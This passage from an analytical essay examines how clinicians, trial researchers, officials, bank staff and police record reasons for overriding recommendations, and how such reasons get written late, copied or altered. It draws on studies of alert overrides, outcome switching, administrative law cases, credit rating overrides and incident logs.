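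Even so, clinicians gave no reason in about 36% of cases. They justified 76% of the opioid orders that triggered an alert, but only 21% of the test orders. The 560 justifications averaged 29 characters. Most named a diagnosis or symptom, added a detail such as a failed alternative, or mentioned a talk with the patient. One justification for an opioid was "kidney stone", and many others were versions of "benefits outweigh risk".

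Three physicians rated each justification from the typed text alone. They had to discuss 70% of the justifications to agree on a category. They considered 29% probably appropriate and 6% probably inappropriate, and couldn't classify the other 65% as either.

The physicians found the reasons for tests easier to judge and accepted about 60% of them, probably because those alerts concerned a narrower question. An alert about a urine test appeared when the record showed no specific symptom, so a clinician who typed "suprapubic tenderness and urgency" had fully addressed it. No diagnosis shows as clearly whether a patient needs an opioid, and the physicians couldn't classify 78% of the reasons for new opioid prescriptions.

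A reviewer judging the kidney stone prescription would have needed to know what else the clinician had tried or ruled out, how many tablets the patient got, and what the clinician expected to happen. A clinician could fit all of that into fewer than 100 characters: "Kidney stone. No ibuprofen (kidney disease). 6 tablets, aim to sleep tonight. Expect no refill." If the patient later asked for more tablets, the reviewer could see that the clinician's expectation was wrong.

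Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some of these details may have been in the full visit notes, which the raters didn't see. The 65% therefore shows how little a reader can learn from the justifications alone, not how many orders were doubtful. Brown and colleagues also suggest that patterns in the justifications could one day help measure clinicians' performance. Unless someone also checked the charts, clinicians could score well on such a measure by typing "alternatives failed, short course" for every patient.

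### Standard lists of reasons

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has published two reports on replacing each hospital's improvised menu of override reasons with a common one. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* by Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) takes reasons from 30 articles and from the record systems of hospitals and software companies, and sorts them into six groups. For example, a recommendation may not apply to the patient, arrive at a bad moment, or be impractical. The purpose is to improve the software. If doctors keep answering that a patient has already had a recommended test, the hospital can look for the missing data.

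In *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) then proposed wording for the menus. One option is "Ordered ____", with a test named in the blank. This is clearly better than "will monitor" because the doctor reports something already done, which a reviewer can verify in seconds.

Other options, such as "Disagree" and "Benefits outweigh risks", are as vague as the ones they would replace, and a doctor could choose them for almost any override. The software's developers would fill in any blanks in the options before a doctor saw them. If a doctor selected "Contraindication: Gastrointestinal bleeding", an analyst using the report's preferred data format would receive only the general code for a contraindication. Nobody had piloted the list in a hospital when the report came out.

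Some experts whom Boxwala and colleagues interviewed expected users to choose a reason carefully only if they thought someone would read it. Their report suggests not asking for a reason where the hospital has no good use for it. The volume of alerts supports that advice. *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts* reports that 73 pharmacists in one health system overrode 93,010 alerts in the last three months of 2024. That is about 20 per pharmacist per working day, so better wording alone is unlikely to make them think carefully about each one.

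### Late, copied and altered notes

Even a specific reason is much less useful if its author wrote it after learning the outcome. One of the best measurements of late entries comes from a study of patients rather than professionals. In 2002, Arthur Stone and colleagues gave 40 people with chronic pain a paper diary to complete at set times each day, in a binder with a hidden light sensor that recorded when it was opened. According to the dates and times they wrote down, the patients made 90% of the entries on schedule, but the sensor confirmed only 11%. The patients never opened the binder on about a third of the days, yet they later filled in most of the entries for those days. Another 40 patients used an electronic diary that didn't accept late entries and completed 94% on time.

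Doctors probably date their records much more accurately than the diary keepers did, because they have more practice and more to lose by misdating them. But the diaries looked complete and punctual, and only the sensor showed that they weren't. Audit trails provide the same check on electronic medical notes.

Copied text also makes it hard to tell when someone formed a judgement. In 2017, Michael Wang and colleagues traced the source of the text in 23,630 progress notes at a San Francisco hospital. In a typical note, the writer had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36% from elsewhere in the record. Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues reported in 2022 that half the text in more than 100 million notes at a Pennsylvania health system duplicated earlier text about the same patient.

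Much of this copying is harmless, since a patient's surgical history doesn't change overnight. It matters when the copied words are the reason for an override. If a colleague wrote "steady on her feet" on Monday and Dr Lewis copied it into Wednesday's discharge note, the note has Wednesday's date but describes what the colleague saw on Monday.

Notes can also include things that didn't happen. In 2019, Carl Berdahl and colleagues sent observers to follow nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient visits. When the doctors wrote that they had asked about a part of the body, such as the heart or lungs, audio recordings confirmed it 38% of the time. The observers confirmed 53% of the physical examinations in the notes. They may have missed some quick examinations, but would have had to miss many to explain the gap.

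There is much less evidence on how often professionals change a record after a patient comes to harm. Audit trails have exposed such changes in individual lawsuits, but usually because somebody was already suspicious, so those cases can't show how common the practice is. A hospital could estimate this by randomly sampling harmed patients and similar unharmed patients, then comparing how often staff edited each group's notes afterwards. It would still have to read the edits, because a doctor who adds a forgotten blood result the next day may be correcting an honest mistake.

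Audit trails also can't show what someone was thinking. If Dr Lewis opened a worrying blood test at 10:35 and signed the discharge at 10:40, the log would contradict any claim that the result wasn't available, but it wouldn't show whether Dr Lewis had read the result or given it any weight.

### Notes drafted by AI

Many doctors now edit and sign notes that an AI scribe has drafted from a transcript of the consultation. The draft is ready within minutes and may record the conversation more accurately than a tired doctor would from memory. In 2025, Elham Asgari and colleagues reported that about 1.5% of the sentences in a large set of AI-drafted notes contained something the consultation didn't support. They tested models that are now well out of date, so current systems probably make fewer such mistakes.

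Better transcription can't capture a reason that nobody said aloud. Suppose the patient's daughter mentions that she is staying for the week, and Dr Lewis remarks that the patient is walking well. The software drafts the note "Steady on her feet, daughter at home, suitable for discharge." If Dr Lewis is discharging the patient because the ward needs the bed, the draft contains a better reason, and Dr Lewis only has to sign it. A doctor who had no clear reason could also sign it, and might later remember the drafted reason as the real one, since people in the choice-blindness experiments sincerely explained choices they had never made.

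Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages suggest that doctors adopt what a draft contains. In 2024, Shan Chen and colleagues had six cancer specialists answer simulated messages, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The content of the edited replies was closer to the AI's drafts than to the doctors' own unaided replies. In a 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each of these four drafts unchanged.

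These studies were small and concerned advice to patients, not reasons for an override. The cancer specialists may also have kept the AI's points because they were good. But someone who read only the finished replies would have assumed that all of the content was the doctors' own judgement.

A direct test would ask doctors for their reasons before they see a draft and then compare those reasons with the signed notes. A hospital's software could follow the same order by having the doctor enter a forecast and a main reason before it shows the draft. It could also keep the original draft alongside the signed version, so that any edits would show what the doctor had thought about. An unedited draft would remain ambiguous, because the doctor may have agreed with every word or may not have read it.

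### Whether record-keeping changes the work

Some researchers worry that demands for records change the work being recorded. In the 1990s, Philip Agre described how companies reorganise work so that computers can track it. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Accountability Capture*, arguing that organisations that use algorithms similarly rearrange work to produce the records an overseer wants, and that employees then adapt to the recording. For example, when companies began logging office attendance, some employees tapped in with their badges, had a coffee and left. Amazon then counted only visits of at least two hours.

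Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who worked with or managed such systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. But 23 said employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One respondent described people changing information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online panel, most had no more than five years' experience, and they were reporting impressions. The survey is good evidence that evasion happens but can't show how common it is.

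The medical audits are strong evidence that people adapt what they write. Doctors typed "CCCC" to get past a comment box. US payment rules rewarded longer lists of questions and examinations, which may explain why the trainees in Berdahl's study listed so many in their notes. In the trial of alerts for older patients, clinicians seem to have added diagnosis codes more often than they cancelled urine tests.

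The audits offer less evidence that asking for a reason changes the decision. At the two sites in Wright and colleagues' study that required a reason, users overrode 93% and 90% of alerts, compared with 90% at the other eight sites combined. The comparison is rough because the sites differed in other ways, but it doesn't suggest that a compulsory menu deters overrides. Typed justifications did reduce prescribing in the antibiotic trial, where colleagues could read them. If that visibility explains the difference, a compulsory menu that nobody reads would do little to make doctors reconsider.

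The bulk edits before an audit are a different problem, because the people who made them knew when the audit would happen. An auditor who saw only the current values would have found nothing wrong. To catch the changes, they would have to check the audit trail for the weeks before and after the audit.

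## Clinical trial registration: evidence from filing the goal in advance

Few of the override reasons in these audits include a goal, so the audits can't show whether stating one in advance limits what people claim later. Clinical trials provide a much larger test. For about 20 years, leading medical journals have told researchers to file a trial's goal in a public registry before the first patient joins. Other researchers have compared those entries with the published articles.

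The stated goal of a trial is its *primary outcome*, the result that researchers choose as the main test of the treatment. They usually measure many secondary outcomes as well. In a trial of a sleeping pill, they might record how quickly people fall asleep, how long they sleep and how rested they feel. If people improve only in how rested they feel, the researchers can write the article as though that had been the aim all along, which is called *outcome switching*.

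### How ten outcomes can produce a success by chance

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This means that a treatment with no effect would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose they test a useless treatment on ten independent outcomes. Each has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant difference, so the chance that at least one shows a difference is

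1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

About half of these false results would make the treatment look harmful. The chance of at least one apparent benefit is therefore 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, which is nine times the 2.5% chance for a single outcome named in advance. Real outcomes are rarely independent. For example, people who fall asleep sooner also tend to sleep longer. This correlation lowers the chance of a false benefit, but researchers can also measure each outcome on several scales and dates, which raises it again.

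### Comparing the plan with the article

*Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004), by An-Wen Chan and colleagues, compared the articles from 102 trials with the protocols, or detailed plans, that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. Researchers in 62% of the trials had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

The trials had about 37 outcomes each, and researchers were more likely to report the significant ones in full. For measures of benefit, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high when the result was significant. At that ratio, researchers who fully reported half of their non-significant results would fully report about 71% of their significant ones.

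Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said they hadn't, despite clear evidence that they had. Some may have forgotten what they planned years earlier, but the answers would have misled anyone who hadn't seen the protocols.

In 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors made advance registration a condition of publication. *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, by Nelson, Tse and colleagues, revisits that policy. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, dates each entry and keeps earlier versions when researchers amend it, much as a locked decision record would.

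*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading journals published in six weeks of 2015. It compared the outcomes reported in each article with those the researchers had specified before the trial began. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change.

Even so, the articles correctly reported only 76% of the 97 primary outcomes. At least one primary outcome was missing in 13 trials. Authors added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that they were new. Undeclared discrepancies appeared in 58 trials (87%), but that figure includes secondary outcomes, so it overstates how often the main goal changed.

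### Fewer successes after registration

If researchers had been choosing their goals after seeing the results, fewer trials should succeed once the goals are fixed in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Researchers had registered every trial published from 2000 onwards before it was published, but none of the earlier ones. The treatment improved the primary outcome in 57% of the earlier trials and 8% of the later ones.

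One possible explanation is that the earlier researchers often chose easier targets, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. Sorting Kaplan and Irvin's list of trials by primary outcome suggests that this accounts for only part of the fall:

| Trials showing a benefit | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |
| Main outcome was an event, such as death, a heart attack or a stroke | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
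| Main outcome was another measure, such as blood pressure | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials might have looked successful, close to the earlier rate. This is the best evidence in the study that registration mattered. However, Kaplan and Irvin didn't compare the earlier articles with their protocols, so they can't show that those researchers switched outcomes.

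Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall, because other changes may have contributed. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the funding agency had become more involved in designing trials. Tougher competition from other drugs doesn't explain the fall, since the later trials were no less likely to use a placebo as the comparison.

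Timing is another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so their entries there can't have fixed the goal before the work began and at most fixed it before publication.

Psychologists have tried a stricter system, the *registered report*, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary articles but only 44% of 71 registered reports.

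A success rate of 96% is hard to believe, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would succeed only 80% of the time. Unlike ordinary articles, registered reports prevent researchers from quietly replacing the hypothesis and journals from rejecting a study for its disappointing result. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributes to the difference in success rates. Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, including attempts to repeat other people's findings, and those would fail more often in any format.

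### Changes that nobody mentions

Outcome switching remains common. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined comparisons covering 6,314 studies, nearly all medical, and estimates that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. More recent comparisons showed no sign of a decline. Of the studies that changed an outcome, only 4% to 19% disclosed a change.

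*Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, by Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Only 69 had been registered in advance, and 24 of those had a substantial discrepancy in a primary outcome. Of the 130 trials, 37 (28%) had been registered in advance and had an article that clearly matched the registration.

A registry entry that matches the published article may have been revised after the trial began. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) compared registry entries for a sample of 292 German trials at four points, from the start of each trial to the latest version, and then compared the latest version with the article. In 55% of the trials, researchers had changed a primary outcome. Many changes were minor, such as measuring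 something at 48 hours instead of 24, but 23% of trials had a major change, such as a new or missing primary outcome. In 14% of trials, the latest entry agreed with the article and the change was visible only in older versions. Of the 161 articles about trials with a changed primary outcome, two mentioned the change.

A change in the registry isn't always an attempt to hide a failure. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 54 trials, researchers made most changes after they had finished collecting data on the main outcome, when they could have known the results. But the most common kind of change was clarifying a vague definition.

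The evidence on motive is mixed. In the 2023 estimates, between 49% and 66% of outcome changes favoured a significant result, but studies with discrepancies were no more likely than others to report a significant result. Carelessness may explain many of these changes. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* shows a clearer pattern in 124 registered studies that followed patients without randomly assigning their treatment. Researchers switched outcomes in 60 of these studies and explained the switch in two. Among the studies with a switch whose direction was clear, 77% favoured a significant result.

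### Who compares the two documents

Registration made outcome switching detectable but didn't stop it, because someone still has to compare the registry entry with the published article and act on any difference. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that any interested reader could make the comparison, although it had taken the team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s editors said inaccurate entries were more a matter for the registries.

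Editors at a third journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that a plan can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Researchers do sometimes need to change a plan, but the team would have been satisfied with a sentence in the article declaring the change.

Giving the information to more people may not be enough. In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, Jones, Adams and colleagues tested this at 13 medical journals. For some manuscripts, they gave the peer reviewers a sheet showing the trial's registration date and registered primary outcome. The published outcome matched one clearly registered in advance in 40% of the trials whose reviewers had the sheet and 38% of the others. With only 173 published trials, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Also, neither the reviewers nor the editors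 who saw the sheet had to act on a mismatch.

Software can now do much of the checking. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare the original and latest registry entries of 150 trials. The program detected 97% of changes to outcomes that appeared in both versions, for $0.13 to $1.80 per trial. Those models are now out of date, so the price should be lower today. Automated checking would remove the excuse that checking takes too long, but an editor would still have to act on the result.

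The program also showed that many entries are vague. In the 75 trials that human raters checked for this, only 13% of the outcomes registered in advance had a complete definition. In one entry, for example, the researchers planned to count patients with "no radiographic progression" on a spinal X-ray score, but didn't state how large a change would count as progression. They could have chosen that limit later without contradicting the entry.

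### From a trial to a discharge

Having many possible goals is an even bigger problem for an override than for a trial. Researchers looking for a success in a failed trial still need a result that would be unusual by chance, while most of what a doctor hopes for from a discharge is likely to happen anyway. Suppose Dr Lewis could later name any of four independent goals, each with a 70% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁴, or more than 99%. Naming one goal on the day of the override lowers this to 70%.

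A discharge entry can also be too vague. "Get her home safely" leaves as much room for later choices as the X-ray score did. As with trials, someone needs to compare the entry with the later claim, although that may be harder to arrange on a ward. A trial's goal usually appears in a published article, whereas Dr Lewis may explain the discharge only in a conversation with a manager or the patient's family. But reading eight lines takes a minute, not several hours. The hospital's software could also require the entry before accepting the discharge order, while a registry can't stop researchers from starting a trial without one.

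About a third of studies have a discrepancy, but that rate can't be used to estimate how often doctors change their account of a goal. Researchers write up a trial whether or not anyone has complained, and a positive result can help their careers, while doctors seldom have to defend a discharge unless it goes badly. The drop in successful heart trials also doesn't suggest that written goals would improve doctors' decisions, because registration changes what researchers can claim about a treatment, not how well it works.

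Fixing the goal in advance also achieves less for one patient than for a trial. A trial has a comparison group and often hundreds of patients, so fixing the goal makes its statistical test meaningful. Dr Lewis has one patient and no comparison group, so a written goal only prevents Dr Lewis from substituting a different goal later.

Researchers have months to plan how to answer one main question, while a doctor may have minutes to decide, and the facts may change by the afternoon. Trials of COVID-19 treatments came closer to a doctor's conditions, because researchers designed many of them in a hurry for a disease they were still learning about. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* reports a switched primary outcome in 104 of 212 trials. Researchers justified the switch in only 16 of those 104. The new disease must have given many of the others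 a good reason to switch too, so having a good reason evidently doesn't ensure that people will write it down.

Changing a trial's goal before anyone has seen the results does little damage, and researchers can often keep the results hidden until the end. Dr Lewis can't hide the outcome, because everyone caring for the patient sees it develop. If the patient has a slight fever at noon, that new fact might justify a new goal, but it may also be the first sign that the discharge was a mistake. A dated amendment shows that Dr Lewis changed the goal after the fever began, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the change was a sensible response or an early excuse.

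Outsiders exposed outcome switching largely because anyone can read a trial registry. Override records about patients are confidential, so a hospital would have to choose who checks them, and that person would probably work for the hospital.

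## Rules and cases from law, banking and emergency work

Government officials often defend a decision with better reasons than the ones they gave when they made it. Courts that review these decisions have therefore had to decide publicly how to treat such changes, whereas a hospital can decide privately how to treat a doctor whose reasons change.

### Judging officials on their original reasons

The American rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A company that owned water, gas and electric utilities was reorganising under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. While the SEC was considering its plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares through brokers for about $328,000. The shares would have had a book value of about $1.16 million in the new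 company. The SEC found no fraud, but it allowed the managers only what they had paid, plus interest. It said it was applying a principle from earlier court decisions that people in a position of trust may not trade in this way.

The justices found no such principle in those decisions. By then the SEC had another argument, based on its experience of reorganisations. It told the Court that managers have so much control over the timing and terms that a strict ban on profiting was justified. The majority accepted that the SEC might have been entitled to act for that reason, but the SEC hadn't done so, and the Court would judge the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

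An appeal court can usually uphold a lower court's correct result for a different reason, because sending the case back would waste time. Courts also regularly uphold federal laws on grounds that Congress never stated (Stack, 2007). The majority treated the SEC differently because Congress had given the SEC, not the courts, the job of deciding what was fair to investors. If a court had supplied the missing reason, it would have been making that decision itself.

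Justice Hugo Black, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the ruling would only make the SEC "use more words". As he expected, the SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, which it justified by explaining how managers can influence a reorganisation for their own benefit. The US Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947.

The US Supreme Court's *DACA Decision* (2020), formally *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, applied the same rule to a much larger dispute. Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) protected about 700,000 people who had come to the US as children from deportation and let them apply to work. Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended the programme in September 2017, and the only reason she gave was that it was illegal. Courts in three cities ruled against her department, and one of them gave it a chance to explain the decision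 better. Nine months after Duke's decision, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded by letting it stand. She repeated that the programme was illegal, but added that it was at least legally doubtful and that there were policy reasons to end it, such as leaving the matter to Congress.

The majority refused to consider the added reasons. When an agency's explanation falls short, it can explain its original reason more fully, or make a new decision for new reasons and follow whatever procedures that requires. Nielsen had chosen to explain Duke's decision, so she was limited to Duke's reason, which didn't cover everything Duke had done. Duke hadn't considered whether people could still be protected from deportation if the work permits and benefits were illegal, or how far people had built their lives around the programme. The Court sent the matter back to the department, although everyone agreed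 that it had the power to end DACA.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule exists to stop lawyers and judges from inventing reasons on an agency's behalf. Nielsen was the official in charge, and her memo showed that the department had already considered the policy questions that the majority accused it of ignoring. He saw little sense in disregarding her explanation and asking the same department for another. The department could "relabel and reiterate" her memo, he wrote, so the ruling would only cause delay.

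The majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". By the time Nielsen wrote, three courts had pointed out flaws in the original explanation. An official who knows the objections can choose reasons to fit them as easily as a lawyer can, and the people affected then have to respond to reasons that keep changing.

### Why deciding again is different

Kavanaugh had a point, because a new decision and a late defence of an old one can contain exactly the same words. But an official who decides again has to consider the current facts and may reach a different conclusion. The new decision also takes effect from its own date, and it doesn't show that the official had good grounds for what happened under the old one.

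Later events suggest that this can matter. The SEC reached the same result the second time, but the Department of Homeland Security restricted DACA while it reconsidered and had not ended the programme when the administration changed in January 2021. Whether that counts for or against the rule depends partly on one's view of DACA. Justice Samuel Alito complained that the courts had stopped the government from ending the programme for an entire presidential term without holding that it lacked the power to do so.

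Similarly, a new entry by Dr Lewis on 10 March can explain a decision to keep the patient at home that day, but it can't change the reason for the discharge on 3 March.

Officials can get round the rule by listing every possible reason at the start. Nielsen described her three reasons as "separate and independently sufficient". If she had put them in a new decision, the department would have needed a court to uphold only one. A doctor who enters five goals for one discharge similarly recovers much of the freedom that naming a goal is supposed to remove.

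The rule also doesn't help when an official gives a false reason when making the decision. In 2019, the Supreme Court considered the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The commerce secretary had said from the start that the answers would help enforce voting rights law. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question well before anyone at the justice department asked for it. The Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived, but it could tell only because it had evidence beyond the official explanation.

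### Late explanations in English courts

English judges leave more room for late explanations. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). Andrei Ermakov, who had moved to London from Greece with his family, asked the council for housing. In January 1994, it refused, saying he had made himself homeless. Its letter said he had a home in Greece and the council wasn't satisfied that he had suffered harassment there. By June, the council had admitted that this reason was inaccurate, and one of its officers swore a statement giving fundamentally different reasons. A judge accepted the new reasons, but the Court of Appeal rejected them and held that Ermakov was entitled to have the refusal quashed.

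Lord Justice Hutchison wrote that late evidence should generally provide "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". An official may correct a copying error or explain an unclear phrase. Councils sometimes ask a court to let a decision stand because they would only make it again. According to the case summary *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, he said that if the original reasons were clearly flawed, a court should agree on the basis of late reasons only in very exceptional cases.

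Judges can disagree about whether later evidence explains the reasons for a decision or alters them. During the pandemic in 2020, Transport for London (TfL) barred taxis from two stretches of a main road in the City of London, and taxi drivers' groups sued. A TfL manager then filed two long witness statements about the decision. In *United Trade Action Group Ltd v Transport for London*, the High Court judge, Lang (2021), excluded all or part of 27 paragraphs of these statements. In one of those paragraphs, the manager said that TfL had limited the hours of the restriction to reduce its effect on taxis. The reason recorded in the document on which TfL had based its decision was to match the hours on neighbouring roads.

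Later that year, in *United Trade Action Group Ltd v TfL*, the Court of Appeal reversed her main ruling without needing the disputed evidence. It said it would have been inclined to admit that evidence, since much of it was background or agreed with documents from the time. But it confirmed that courts will not generally admit a statement that contradicts the record, and it thought they were unlikely to admit a long explanation where officials had recorded almost no reasons. An official who wrote a short but accurate note can therefore expand on it later.

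The same judgment protects officials from hindsight. Lang had criticised TfL for fearing a rise in traffic that never came. The Court of Appeal held that the fear was reasonable when TfL made the decision, and that later traffic figures couldn't undermine it. Similarly, a reviewer who won't let Dr Lewis add new reasons after the patient comes back shouldn't treat the patient's return as proof that Dr Lewis was careless.

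Dated drafts can help a court test a late explanation. In August 2024, a planning inspector rejected a developer's plan for ten houses. She hadn't considered an undertaking to sell three of them at a discount, which was sent on the day of her final deadline, and her decision letter didn't explain why. In a witness statement written five months later, she said the undertaking would have made no difference. In *Tiwana Construction Ltd v SSHCLG*, the High Court judge, Eyre (2025), looked at all the material to establish what had happened, but treated how far it could help either side as a separate question.

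A draft of the decision from a week before the undertaking arrived supports the inspector's claim, because in it she rejected the plan even after giving credit for three discounted houses. The draft decision is less consistent with her later remark that she had already found the developer's draft agreement flawed. She had noted a weakness in the agreement at the time, but concluded that the plan would meet the affordable housing policy if eligible buyers came forward.

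### Overridden credit ratings

Courts examine one decision at a time, and only when somebody sues, but EU banking law requires banks to track all their overrides and check the results. With a banking supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own models to rate how likely borrowers are to default, and the ratings affect how much capital it must hold against its loans. An override that improves a borrower's rating may therefore make the loan cheaper for the bank.

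Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to set out when staff may override a model's input data or the rating it produces, and who is responsible for approving the override. Banks must document the overrides and analyse how the loans perform afterwards. The analysis must include results for each person responsible, which is close to the count Meehl wanted for clinicians.

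A rating normally implies a forecast, though the article doesn't mention one. Someone who moves a borrower from a grade with a 2% default rate to a grade with a 1% rate has made a prediction that the bank can score, whatever reason they give. But defaults are rare, so scoring it takes many cases. If one person makes this change for 200 borrowers, the chance of two or fewer defaults is 68% if the person's grades are right and 24% if the model's are. Two defaults would favour the person's judgement, but not strongly, and few people override 200 ratings quickly.

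The European Commission's (2022) rules for assessing banks' models require supervisors to check compliance with every requirement, however minor, at all times and not only when a bank first applies. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed the models of 65 banks and identified thousands of shortcomings, so banks had often failed to follow the rules on models in general. There is little public evidence about overrides in particular, because banks share their analyses with supervisors and seldom publish them.

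In a 2012 study of small-business lending at nine Swiss banks, Martin Brown and colleagues found that loan officers seemed to use their discretion mainly to smooth ratings, so that a client whose calculated rating fell would not face a sudden rise in interest. There was little sign that the officers had information about the client's risk that the model lacked. Protecting a good client from such a rise may be a sensible goal, but loan performance alone can't show whether it was worth pursuing.

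Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl studied nearly a quarter of a million loan applications at a large European bank and found that loan officers whose pay depended on how much they lent re-entered an applicant's details more often when the first attempt fell short of the cut-off. Once the score was high enough, the model recommended the loan, so a count of rejected recommendations would have missed these cases. Article 172 covers changes to a model's inputs as well as its outputs, but a bank can analyse only the attempts its software saves.

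### Decision logs in police and emergency work

A police commander's decisions are much harder to score than a credit rating, because serious incidents are rare and no two are alike. UK practice relies on logs instead. Police in England and Wales use the National Decision Model, in which a commander considers the available information, the threat, legal powers and options, then acts and reviews the decision. Under the guidance, commanders should record their reasons. JESIP, the shared guidance for police, fire and ambulance services, also calls for logging decisions and the reasons for them. At a major incident, a trained *loggist* may write the log so that the commander can keep working.

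National police guidance also states that reviewers will judge decisions about risk by the quality of the decision-making, not by the outcome. Reviewers can do this only if they can find out what the commander knew and intended.

The public inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people in May 2017, had no decision record for one important choice. Sixteen minutes after the explosion, the police duty officer running the initial response declared Operation Plato, the national plan for responding to a moving attack by armed terrorists. He didn't tell the ambulance and fire services. Following the plan strictly could have meant withdrawing unprotected staff from the area where people lay injured. In 2018, an official review led by Lord Kerslake praised the decision to let the staff stay.

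In 2021, the officer told the inquiry that he had deliberately kept the declaration from the other services because he expected them to withdraw. Lawyers for bereaved families challenged this account. Forgetting to pass on a message would be understandable in a control room with far more calls than it could handle, and deliberately withholding it might be too. But if the officer forgot, control rooms need more staff, whereas if he withheld the message on purpose, the plan itself may need to change. A log entry such as "Plato declared, not telling ambulance, medics must stay" would have settled which it was.

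A missing log didn't cause that night's failures, and few people could write a full entry in such conditions, but a loggist or a voice recorder could have captured a single sentence.

After a crush at the Hillsborough football ground in Sheffield in 1989 led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool supporters, senior officers told police not to make their usual notes in their official pocketbooks. Officers wrote their recollections on plain paper instead, and the force and its lawyers reviewed them. In 2012, an independent panel found substantial changes to 164 police statements. In 116 of them, the changes removed or altered comments unfavourable to the force. The panel could show this because the earlier versions survived, but nobody could recover what the officers would have written in their pocketbooks that evening.

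### Medical notes as evidence

The General Medical Council, which licenses UK doctors, requires them to write notes at the time of events or as soon as possible afterwards. A late note can be honest, but the doctor has to show when they wrote it.

The best-known case of an audit trail exposing a falsified medical record is that of Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester. He murdered Winifred Mellor in May 1998, then added a history of heart trouble to her computer record and backdated the entries by months. His software had stored the true dates, and prosecutors used them to show that he had typed the entries on the day she died. The same kind of log can also clear an honest doctor whom a family accuses of changing a note.

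Lawyers now ask for these logs in ordinary negligence cases. In 2016, a New York court ordered Highland Hospital in Rochester to hand over the audit trail for a patient who had died, to help establish a senior emergency doctor's role in the patient's care.

Lawyers and insurers who defend doctors commonly advise them to write down why they departed from a guideline. English law doesn't require doctors to follow guidelines, and a doctor can defend a decision by showing that a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same. But in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that a judge may reject those colleagues' opinion if it has no logical basis. Doctors who made no note also have to persuade the court, perhaps years later, that they had their stated reason at the time. The hospital's software may have recorded that it displayed a warning and the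 doctor dismissed it. The mock-jury experiments suggest that such a warning makes the doctor's position worse if it proves correct.

Many doctors worry that a candid note will help somebody sue them. A note such as "Score 30%, sending her home anyway, ward full" would help a hospital learn from its overrides, but it would also be very useful to the family's lawyer in a lawsuit.

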